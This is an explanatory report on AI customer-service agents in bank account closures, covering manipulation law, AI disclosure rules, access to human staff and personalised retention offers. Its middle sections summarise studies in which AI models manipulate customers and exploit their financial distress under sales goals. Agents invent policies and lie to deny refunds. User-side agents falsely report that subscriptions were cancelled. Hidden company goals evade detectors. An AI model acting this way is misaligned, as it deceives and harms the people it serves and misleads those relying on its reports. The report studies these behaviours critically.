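Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm.

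Maya's case could meet the first three conditions. If she stays because the agent made her feel guilty, it has arguably used a manipulative technique to change her decision. A weak attempt would not meet the second condition, because an annoying sentence she can easily ignore doesn't appreciably impair her judgement.

The condition about harm is a bigger obstacle. If Maya banks in Ireland and stays for another year, she loses €144. The Act's preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on people's health or financial interests, and says that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects in their experiments, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, so their results are of little help in judging when the legal threshold is met.

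Retention talk could still cause significant harm in some cases. An agent might persuade someone in debt to keep an account whose overdraft charges take much of their income, or talk a woman out of closing a joint account that an abusive former partner can empty.

It is unclear whether small losses to many customers can together count as significant harm. Article 5 mentions harm to a group, which might cover thousands of customers who each pay one more €12 fee. But a court might require the harm to be significant for the people in the group. It has some reason to be cautious, since the fine for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

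### How well these tactics work on people

No published experiment appears to have tested retention tactics used by a bank's AI agent on real customers. The closest evidence comes from studies of online forms, companion apps, shopping and investment decisions.

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered people an identity-theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. One group could simply accept or decline the plan, a second saw mild dark patterns, and a third saw aggressive ones. In the aggressive version, people who declined had to sit through more screens about identity theft before they could finish.

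In an experiment described in slides published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. If people who abandoned the experiment are counted as having declined, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%.

That adjustment matters for banks. The figures imply that roughly one person in eight gave up during the aggressive version. In the experiment, those people didn't get the plan, but a bank customer who gives up on closing an account keeps it. If the people who gave up were counted as retained customers, the aggressive patterns would have retained nearly half the group.

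The mild patterns also provoked less anger, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A bank that looks only at complaints could therefore miss the tactics that work best without upsetting anyone. But the experiment tested whether people would accept an unfamiliar product through a web form. Customers who have already decided to leave their bank may be more resistant.

De Freitas and colleagues studied how AI companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play users of six apps, said goodbye after four exchanges, and classified the replies by hand, 200 per app. On average, 37.4% of replies from five of the apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. The difference suggests that these replies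 depend on how a company builds its app and are not an unavoidable feature of language models.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect. Pleas such as "I exist solely for you" kept people for 42 seconds.

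In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely anyway, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. A further experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a customer doesn't need to have bonded with the agent for it to work.

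This is some of the best evidence about goodbyes, but the experiment measured how long people stayed in a chat, not whether they kept an account open. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the experiment didn't test whether the replies could reverse a decision people had made themselves. A bank's agent also has no romance or friendship to exploit. But it could easily copy the message that worked best. Most people would be curious if it said, "Before I close it, there's something you should know about your account," and sometimes they would need the information.

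*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an AI shopping agent just listed those books first, 26.8% of participants chose one, which was not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the researchers told the agent to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%. When they also labelled the books "Sponsored" and warned people in advance, the share was 55.5%, which was not significantly lower.

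A bank can therefore expect that instructing an agent to persuade customers will affect their choices much more than having it mention an offer, and it shouldn't rely on a label to neutralise the pressure. The size of the effect will probably be different in banking, because most people have only a weak preference between two unfamiliar books, whereas Maya has decided to close her account.

The DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to banking. In its finance experiment, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with an AI model that argued for one of the funds or read cards that did the same. The model changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more of its users staked bonus money on their choice. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, rather than only giving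 it a side to argue for, made no significant difference on either measure. If that holds for retention, a bank may gain little more from manipulation than from ordinary argument.

Customers can also recognise some tactics more easily than others. In the scenario study by Shi and colleagues, 34 people aged 18 to 29 compared manipulative replies with neutral ones. Thirty-one noticed when a chatbot pushed particular products, but only 19 noticed needlessly long replies and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Maya would probably spot a sales pitch but might not notice that the agent was stalling. The study was small, its participants all used chatbots regularly, and they saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which real customers don't.

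### Whether models use these tactics

A model can manipulate people even if the company never tells it to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations, some of them financial. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to get the customer to take the other one.

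In one example, an airline customer short of money could choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When it had a sales goal, it recommended the voucher and cited her tight finances as the reason.

Across the nine open-source models, the goal raised the share of replies that pushed the less suitable option from 13.9% to 54.1%. Promising points for success raised the share to 69.3%. The models also exploited what customers disclosed about their circumstances and feelings. The goal increased the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more when a customer said money was extremely tight than when she said it was no issue. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 percentage points.

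The choice of model matters a great deal. Google's Gemini models followed the goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in no more than 2.1% under any instruction. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, often pushed the goal but became less exploitative when customers mentioned money problems. In one reply, it advised such a customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

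The experiment tested single replies to invented customers, so it doesn't show how the models would behave after a customer had refused three times. In every case, the goal also conflicted with the model's own advice, so this behaviour should be less common when a bank's offer suits the customer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as agents in longer conversations of up to ten agent turns. The agents handled requests such as refunds and subscription cancellations, with another model playing the customer. Before scoring a conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew what the customer was entitled to. They then either gave the agent a business reason to deny that entitlement, without mentioning lying, or told it to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation.

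On average, the models lied in about a quarter of conversations when given only the business reason and in 69% when given the explicit instruction. Without either, no model with reported results lied in more than 2.1% of conversations. Rates again varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 did not lie in any scored conversation, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half when given only a business reason. Among the lies about subscriptions, 95% involved an invented policy and 90% involved coercion.

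If a bank tells its agent to "maximise retention" and doesn't specify how, some models will invent obstacles to account closure that nobody asked for. The bank can check for this before launch by running the same closure requests with and without the retention target.

Customers who use their own AI agents to cancel aren't fully protected either. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested such agents and found that none accepted a discount or pause in 1,343 obstructed attempts to cancel when the user had ruled out offers in advance. Without that instruction, some agents didn't treat "please cancel" as a refusal of offers. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told its user that the subscription had been cancelled. If Maya asks an agent to close her account, she should tell it not to accept any offers, then check that the account has closed.

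### AI agents compared with retention staff

People who think AI agents are worse than retention staff can point to their scale. Suppose a clerk handles 40 closure requests a day for 220 days a year. If she routinely makes customers feel guilty, she affects 8,800 of them a year. An agent that does the same while handling all of a bank's 100,000 requests affects every customer who asks to close an account. It can also ask again without getting tired or embarrassed.

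Another concern is that AI agents may tailor manipulation to each customer's weaknesses. A clerk who notices that a caller is anxious may not know how to exploit it, but the models that Jiang and colleagues tested tended to have a matching tactic for each weakness. They mostly exploited distress by promising relief, and money worries by presenting the cost as a saving or an investment. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade.

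One argument for using AI agents is that they have no bonus to lose, whereas a clerk whose bonus depends on how many customers she persuades to stay loses money when she closes an account quickly. But the experiment that promised models points for success shows that a bank can recreate this incentive with a few words in its instructions. Agents therefore have this advantage only if the bank doesn't give them a retention target.

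An agent can also be more consistent than human staff. If the bank discovers that its agent is pressuring bereaved customers, it can change the instructions for every conversation the same day. Retraining a retention desk takes longer, and some staff will go back to their old scripts. The agent's replies still vary, so the bank has to check that the change worked.

Finally, a chat leaves a complete written record. Banks record many phone calls too, but text is easier to search and to check with software. A detector trained by Jiang and colleagues distinguished exploitative sales messages from other ones with 83% accuracy when it saw both the customer's message and the reply. It was much worse at identifying whether a company had ordered the pressure. When the company had told a commercial model to hide its goal, the researchers' detectors did little better than chance. A transcript is therefore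 good evidence that an agent pressured a customer, but it is much less reliable for establishing whether the company told it to.

Both sides are partly right, because whether an AI agent treats customers better than a clerk depends mainly on the bank. An agent that closes accounts promptly and mentions the no-fee account once would treat customers better than a clerk who must retain three more customers to earn her bonus. An agent with a retention target and a model that follows the bank's instructions could do more damage than any single clerk. No study appears to have compared agents and clerks on the same closure requests. A bank could do so by randomly assigning customers to an agent or a clerk, then comparing how many finish closing their accounts, how many feel pressured, and how many of those who stay regret it three months later.

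## Knowing that one is talking to a machine, and reaching a person

Maya might react differently to "I worked hard to find you this deal" if she knew that software had written it. She might also want to talk to a member of staff instead. Telling her that she is talking to an AI and letting her reach a person are separate protections, and a law can require either without the other.

### The EU duty to disclose an AI

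Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not postpone this duty. The rule now covers banks' AI customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026).

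The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets four conditions for the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The software must be an AI system, hold a genuine two-way exchange, communicate directly, and do so with natural persons. Maya's agent meets all four. An older chatbot that only returns prewritten answers may not, because the Commission excludes tools that merely provide automated responses. The duty also doesn't cover a clerk who sends replies drafted by an AI, since the customer is then dealing with a person.

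A provider deciding whether an interaction is obviously with an AI, and so exempt from disclosure, has to consider how it would appear to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant. The European Commission wants this exception read restrictively because it deprives people of information. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* also describes the exception as narrow. foxxelabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*, a summary of the draft guidelines for Irish developers, concluded that help-desk chatbots would probably have to disclose that they are AI. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought the draft useful for customer support but of limited practical value to non-specialists.

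A bank could hardly rely on the exception if its agent were called "Emma" and had a photograph of a smiling woman. It would have a better argument if the agent had a robot icon, but would gain almost nothing from that argument, because the disclosure can be as short as "I'm the bank's AI assistant." The fine for failing to disclose can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The rule has no exemption for established customers. The bank must give the information clearly by the start of the first interaction, so it might argue that a notice in Maya's first chat covers all later ones. That argument is risky because the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), expects providers to inform people "effectively and consistently" for as long as the system is in use. A label that stays in the chat window and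 changes when a staff member takes over would remove the doubt.

The duty to tell Maya that she is talking to a machine falls on the provider, which may or may not be the bank. Under the guidelines, a company is a provider if it builds a chatbot in-house, or modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name. If the bank uses a vendor's finished product unchanged, the vendor is normally the provider. It is less clear who the provider is when a bank only writes instructions for a vendor's agent and renames it, although the Act also treats a company that commissions a system as a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

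Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it so that other software can detect its origin. The customer won't notice the marking. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 50, but an agent there that claims or implies that it is human, for example by mentioning a lunch break, would still risk breaching the general bans on misleading customers.

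### American bot laws and national banks

No general federal statute in the United States requires a business to tell customers when they are talking to software. A few states have passed such laws, which apply in different circumstances. The last column of this table is an inference from the laws' wording.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Whether it covers Maya's chat |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, so as to deceive them about the content and encourage a sale | Only if the bank intends to deceive her and a retention offer counts as encouraging a sale |
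| Utah's AI law of 2024, amended in 2025 | A customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a person or an AI, in connection with a consumer transaction | Only if she asks, and less certainly if closing an account isn't a transaction |
| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | A chatbot used in trade could make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Probably, unless an exemption for regulated businesses applies |

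California's law gives an established customer the weakest protection. Maya isn't buying anything when she asks to leave, and a three-month fee waiver on her existing account is hard to call a sale. An offer to open a different account fits the law's wording better, but someone would still have to prove that the bank meant to deceive her and didn't just forget to label its agent. Newer laws in California and New York about companion chatbots don't help, because they exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service.

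Maine's law doesn't require intent, so it comes closest to the European rule. It relies on the state's general statute on unfair trade practices, which exempts some conduct that regulators permit. A bank could try to claim that exemption, but no regulator appears to have expressly permitted banks to pass software off as staff.

National banks, which hold a federal charter, have a further defence. Federal law overrides state laws that prevent or significantly interfere with the exercise of their powers. A regulation of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, their main supervisor, lists "disclosure requirements" among the state limits that don't bind them when they take deposits. A national bank could argue that a state rule requiring a notice about AI is a disclosure requirement.

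The argument looks weak because the regulation concerns the business of taking deposits, and telling customers they are talking to a bot hardly interferes with that business. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to look closely at how much a state law interferes and to compare it with the laws in earlier cases. Under that approach, the bot laws probably bind national banks, but no court appears to have decided the point.

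Even without state law, the federal ban on deception covers the clearest abuse. If Maya asks, "Are you a real person?" and the agent answers "Yes", it has made a false express claim, which regulators presume to be material. Failure to disclose that the agent is a machine is harder to challenge, because she would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead her about something that affected her choice. An undisclosed agent that says "I'll get in trouble if you leave" could meet that test, since the plea works on her only if she thinks a person will get in trouble.

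### The EU right to a person

Directive 2023/2673 added Article 16d as well as the dark-pattern rule in Article 16e. Article 16d requires traders that sell financial services at a distance to explain those services adequately, and it gives consumers a right to human intervention when the trader uses online tools such as chatbots.

The right is much stronger before the customer signs than afterwards. Under recital 40 of the directive, consumers should "always" be able to reach a person before the contract, free of charge and during business hours. After the contract, they can ask for one only "in justified cases" and without undue burden for the trader. The recital's examples are renewing a contract, major difficulties for the consumer, and a need for further explanation of the terms, with no mention of closing an account.

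Someone arguing for Maya would start with the phrase "this could include", which introduces those examples and leaves the list open. Ending a contract is as important a decision as renewing one, and a bank may refuse to reverse it. She may also need the terms explained, such as whether she still owes a fee or has to give notice. If the agent keeps answering with offers, the bank itself has created a difficulty for her.

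The bank would reply that "justified" must exclude some requests. Closing an account is routine, and the right exists so that customers understand how a contract affects their finances. Someone who writes "Please close my account" has already decided and needs no explanation. If such an ordinary request qualified, almost any would, and the distinction between the two stages would disappear.

Cost is a weak reason for a bank not to let customers reach a person. If the bank receives 100,000 closure requests a year, 10% of those customers ask for a person, and each conversation takes ten minutes, staff spend about 1,670 hours a year on these conversations, which is roughly the work of one full-time clerk.

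A plain closure request is probably not a justified case while the agent is ready to carry it out. It becomes one when the agent misunderstands the request, refuses it, or won't proceed until the customer has heard more offers. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Maya has a stronger claim to speak to a person if the agent suggests that she move to another account. That would probably be a new contract, which would put her back at the pre-contractual stage, where she can ask for a person without giving a reason. Without such an offer, the bank might dispute that she has this right.

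The right has two other limits. It covers only contracts concluded at a distance, so a customer who opened her account in a branch may not have it unless national law goes further. Where another EU law on a financial service has its own rules on adequate explanations, those rules apply instead. The preamble lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution as examples. It mentions the Payment Accounts Directive only for its rules on pre-contractual information, which suggests that Article 16d applies to current accounts.

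Data-protection law gives people a separate right to human intervention in certain decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that closes an account at Maya's request carries out her decision, so the right hardly matters. If the agent instead concludes that she has failed the identity check and refuses to release her $900, she can fairly argue that the software has made a significant decision about her.

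### Broader promises of human support

The EU's coming payments regulation will guarantee human support for some payment problems, but the article that creates this right doesn't cover account closure. Article 53 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) requires free human support, at least during business hours, for customers who report a lost, stolen or misused payment instrument or ask the bank to unblock one. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes the right more broadly than this binding article does, announcing that users must have access to human customer support and "not only chatbots".

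The regulation is not yet law. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). If it passes, most of it will apply no earlier than autumn 2028.

Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 goes further. It forbids the companies it covers from using automated answering as their only channel, and customers can ask for a person. Companies should also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. They have until late December 2026 to adapt. Spanish banks also have their own sector rules on customer service, so it is not yet clear how much the new law adds when someone is closing an account.

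In the UK, paragraph 9.18 of the FCA's guidance FG22/5 raises the need for a "real-time human interface", such as a phone line or a live chat with staff. The guidance leaves firms to work out when their customers need one, so it doesn't ban digital-only services. But a bank has to be able to deal with unusual problems and vulnerable customers, and it can't show this if everyone who asks for help is sent back to the same AI agent.

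In its August 2024 guidance on generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects banks to tell customers that generative AI is being used and explain its limitations. It also expects banks, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out and request human intervention. If an opt-out isn't feasible, customers should be able to ask for a review of the AI's decision. Under this guidance, Maya could switch from the chat to a person before hearing any offer. The guidance isn't a statute, but banks there have good reason to follow it because it comes from their supervisor.

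The EU might yet adopt a general right to reach a person. Before the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended that any such right in the act not overburden start-ups and small firms, a concern that applies to few retail banks.

### Doom loops and the American gap

The best-known official criticism of bank chatbots is the CFPB's 2023 report. The agency estimated that 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had one. The report also popularised the term "doom loop" for being stuck with a chatbot that keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person.

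The report quotes complaints customers sent to the agency. One person trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due tried repeatedly to get help from the virtual assistant without success, and expected a late fee. Another received a debt collection notice from a company she had never dealt with, and its chat kept directing her to log in to an account she didn't have. Several chat agents told a third customer that the bank had opened or would open a dispute, but it never appeared. Customers who found a way to reach staff sometimes faced long waits.

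The complaints show how chatbots fail, but not how often. The report quotes only eight, which the agency chose, and customers who had no problems are unlikely to have filed complaints. The report also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human afterwards, but those figures came from a magazine article about customer service in general.

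Banks can respond with polls for the American Bankers Association, in which well over 90% of customers have rated their bank's online and mobile services as good or better. These polls have the opposite weakness, since most people use an app to check a balance or move money, and very few are trying to leave the bank. A 95% satisfaction rate among those 98 million chatbot users would still leave nearly five million dissatisfied.

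The technology has also changed. Many of the chatbots in the report recognised only a limited set of phrases, and customers got stuck in a loop when their problem fell outside it. An agent built on a language model can interpret Maya's message. If she gets stuck, it is more likely because the bank has instructed the agent to make three offers. The report came closer to that problem in its warning that banks might invest in software that promotes products and neglect software that solves problems.

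An endnote says that the report isn't intended to impose obligations, define rights or interpret any law. The report was therefore never binding, even before the agency withdrew much of its guidance in 2025 and later removed old material from its website. A customer can't sue a bank for ignoring it, but a lawyer can still use it to show that banks had fair warning.

Federal law requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to respond in a timely manner when customers ask for information about their accounts. In October 2023 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion that treated some obstacles to such requests as possible violations, including very long waits and chatbots that don't understand the question. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the statute remains in force. The statute could help Maya find out whether her account is still open and what she owes, but it doesn't oblige the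 bank to close the account, because a request to close an account is more than a request for information.

In August 2024 the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no such rule followed.

The main proposal in Congress is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced in July 2025. It would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. As introduced, the bill relies on the FTC for enforcement, which has no authority over banks, so it might not cover them even if it passed.

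### Maya asks for a person and gets another offer

Suppose Maya declines the first offer and writes, "Can I talk to someone?" The agent replies, "Of course! Before I connect you, did you know you could earn a $25 bonus?"

In the UK this is probably an unreasonable barrier, and more clearly so than a second offer alone. She has made two requests and the bank has acted on neither. The offer doesn't help her decide whether she wants a person, so the bank can hardly call it appropriate friction. In the EU, the agent's persistence counts towards finding an aggressive practice, although one extra offer is unlikely to be enough. If her case is justified under Article 16d, or if the bonus requires a new account, the agent is also delaying something she is entitled to.

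American law doesn't directly address whether an AI agent may delay a customer who asks for a person, so the result depends on how much the delay harms the customer and what the agent tells her. A bank deceives her if its agent says "all our colleagues are busy" when they aren't. If the agent makes her read one more offer before connecting her, and doesn't lie to her, the delay is probably only an annoyance.

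The agent can usefully ask one question before the transfer: "I can close the account now, or connect you to a colleague. The wait is about 12 minutes. Which would you prefer?" This gives Maya a faster option she may not have known about. It differs from the bonus message because either answer gets her what she asked for. If she still wants a person, the agent should connect her without asking again.

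### The handover to a retention clerk

Suppose the agent immediately transfers Maya to the retention desk, where she waits 25 minutes. The clerk then asks for her name, repeats the identity check, and goes through three offers. Although Maya has reached a person, she is worse off than if she had stayed with the agent.

Laws that guarantee access to a human seldom specify which employee it must be. Recital 40 describes human intervention on behalf of the trader, which literally includes a retention clerk. But the purpose of the intervention is to help the customer understand her position, and a clerk who earns a bonus for keeping her is badly placed to explain it. The safer choice is an employee who can close the account and isn't judged on how many customers stay.

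A long queue to reach a person about closing an account is easiest to challenge in the UK, where FCA guidance discourages making customers wait disproportionately longer to leave than to buy. If a bank answers calls about new accounts in two minutes and calls about closures in 25, its phone records are evidence of the disparity. In the United States, a regulator would ask how many customers hang up and then pay another fee. In the EU, a long queue that the contract doesn't mention can count as a disproportionate barrier to ending the contract.

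Much of this harm comes from poor design, and the bank can avoid it by having the agent pass on what it already knows:

- the time of Maya's first clear request to close the account
- the result of the identity check
- where she wants the $900 sent, if she has said
- the offers she has already declined

Without this record, the clerk treats her as a new caller and starts the offers again. She then hears six offers, even though the agent and the clerk each stopped at the limit of three.

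The agent should also start the closure before it transfers Maya. Asking for a person doesn't withdraw her instruction to close the account, unless she says she wants to discuss whether to stay. If she hangs up while waiting, the closure continues, and at most the bank has to ask her where to send the money. If the transfer pauses the closure, the bank retains every customer who hangs up before reaching a person.

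### When a compulsory handover is the obstacle

A bank that worries about these problems might let only staff close accounts, but this can be worse for the customer. If Maya writes at 8 p.m. on a Saturday and the closure team starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, she waits 37 hours for a closure the agent could have completed in three messages. If the monthly fee falls due on Sunday, the wait also costs her $12, unless the bank dates the closure from her first message.

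A compulsory handover is easier to justify in particular cases. Staff should probably take over when a customer seems to be acting on a fraudster's instructions, when joint account holders are in dispute, or when a relative is closing a dead person's account. A wrong closure could then do serious harm, and a person may notice something the agent misses. The bank can justify a handover for every closure only if it has evidence that its agent often gets ordinary ones wrong.

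Even then, the bank would have to explain why the agent may open accounts but not close them. If the agent can check a new customer's identity and accept her deposit outside business hours, the bank will struggle to argue that it needs a member of staff to return the money once it knows her.

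## Personalised offers and unequal treatment

So far, Maya's bank has made the same three offers to every customer who asks to leave. It could save money by making offers selectively, because an AI agent can look up a score for each customer before it replies. Two customers with the same account who send the same message may then get different answers. This raises four concerns: customers in the same position may pay different prices, a protected group may get fewer offers, the bank may exploit a customer's vulnerability, and customers who threaten to leave may gain at the expense of those who stay.

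### How a bank chooses whom to keep

A bank can start with a risk score, which estimates how likely a customer is to leave within a set period. *Beyond Churn* (Chopra, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Royal Bank of Canada, describes a model that predicts which customers will move money to another institution within 90 days. Its 346 inputs include balances, past transfers, income and age band. In a test on a large bank's records, 86.4% of its warnings were right, and it identified 75.1% of the cases in which money left. The model multiplies the probability by the amount at stake, so a customer with a 60% chance of moving $20,000 ranks far above one with a 95% chance of moving $1,000. Staff review the ranking before anyone contacts a customer.

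To judge whether an offer would change a customer's mind, a bank needs to estimate uplift, which is the chance that she will stay if she gets the offer minus the chance that she will stay without it. A risk score doesn't measure this. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024) describes four types of customer. "Persuadables" stay only if they get the offer, "sure things" stay anyway, "lost causes" leave anyway, and "do-not-disturbs" become more likely to leave if the company approaches them.

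Suppose Ben has the same account and $900 balance as Maya, but has only complained about the fee. Each account earns the bank $171 a year, $144 from fees and $27 from the deposit. A three-month waiver costs the bank $36 for each customer who stays, including those who would have stayed without it.

| | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving without the offer | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of leaving with the offer | 88% | 20% |
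| Uplift | 2 points | 20 points |
| Expected extra income | $3.42 | $34.20 |
| Expected cost of the waiver | $4.32 | $28.80 |
| Expected profit from the offer | −$0.90 | $5.40 |

Maya is more than twice as likely as Ben to leave, but the bank loses money by making her the offer and gains by making it to him.

Two field experiments in *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) support this reasoning by showing that the customers most likely to leave are not necessarily the best targets. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell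 Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

In an earlier experiment, a retention offer made customers more likely to leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (2016), studied 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and recommended a plan that would have saved them money in each of the previous three months. It also offered $15 of credit a month for three months. Only 828 accepted. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had phoned left, compared with 6.4% of those it hadn't. The researchers found evidence that the calls reduced customers' inertia and reminded them how much they were spending.

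These companies weren't banks, and they approached people who hadn't asked to leave. Maya has already overcome her inertia, so an offer is less likely to backfire, but it may also achieve little. Uplift is also difficult to estimate, because the bank has to withhold the offer from a random group and compare results, and small differences are hard to distinguish from chance variation. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) therefore argues that predicting what customers will do can sometimes be a better way to choose targets than estimating an offer's effect directly. A bank that follows the evidence would still probably drop the rule that its agent must make three offers to everyone.

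### Different prices for equal customers

If the bank waives Ben's fee but not Maya's, they pay different prices for the same account even though they cost the bank the same to serve. No general rule in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union forbids this. Some laws require a company to disclose that it has personalised a price.

Under EU Directive 2023/2673, which also introduced the ban on dark patterns in Article 16e, traders must tell consumers if they personalised a price "on the basis of automated decision making". They must do this in good time before a distance contract binds the consumer (Article 16a(1)(i) in the text published by the Council of the EU). The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 27 that some traders adapt prices to each consumer's price sensitivity.

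Article 16a doesn't require the trader to reveal the ordinary price, the data it used, or whether the customer is paying more than others. Suppose Maya banks in Ireland, and the agent offers her a new savings account at 3% because a model predicts she will accept it, while other customers get 4%. On €900, she earns €9 a year less. She learns from the notice that the rate is personal, but not that 4% was available. *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020), which concerns an earlier EU disclosure duty for other goods and services, also discusses a right to know the "impersonal price".

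The duty also doesn't cover most retention offers. A fee waiver on an existing account probably isn't a new contract, so the bank doesn't have to give the notice. A different exception applies if Maya moves to another current account. Under Article 16a(10), where another EU law has its own rules on information before a contract, those rules apply instead, and recital 17 lists the Payment Accounts Directive among those laws. Maya would therefore probably get the notice for the savings account but not for a new current account, unless her country has adopted stricter rules.

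Even when the duty applies, the customer may not see the notice when it would be useful. In a chat, the bank can put it on a second screen, as long as she gets it before the contract. On the phone, the bank can send it immediately after the contract if she explicitly agrees to hear only the main points. If the notice bothered her, she would then have to use her 14-day right to withdraw.

New York has a much blunter rule, in force since 10 November 2025 according to the Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025). Companies that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." If a company ignores a warning letter, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

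But the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) has two exemptions, and either would exclude Maya's offer. The law doesn't cover financial institutions that are subject to federal financial-privacy rules. It also doesn't cover offers to existing subscribers that are below their contract price, as most retention discounts are. Under the second exemption, even a streaming service could personalise such a discount without telling the subscriber.

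### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

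If software scores Maya and the agent then withholds an offer without involving staff, the decision is solely automated, even though two systems share the work. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be the decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

The significance condition is harder to meet, and missing a €36 waiver is probably too minor. The EU data-protection authorities' non-binding guidelines on Article 22 give two examples that come closer: prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a service, and repeated advertising of high-interest loans to a person in financial difficulty.

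Article 21 is more useful to Maya because it doesn't require a significant effect. She can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the bank must then stop. A retention offer chosen by a score probably counts as direct marketing. If she writes, "Stop using my data to work out what to offer me," the agent should record that as an objection and make no more offers chosen by a score, in this chat or later.

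The UK has the same right to object. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK version of Article 22, so a bank has more freedom to automate significant decisions. It must still inform the customer and let her contest the result and reach a person.

### Offers that disadvantage protected groups

A bank discriminates directly if it refuses someone an offer because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race. Indirect discrimination, known in the United States as disparate impact, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Uplift models can easily produce indirect discrimination because they search for any pattern that predicts a customer's response. Even without data on race, a model can use postcodes or shopping habits that are closely linked to race.

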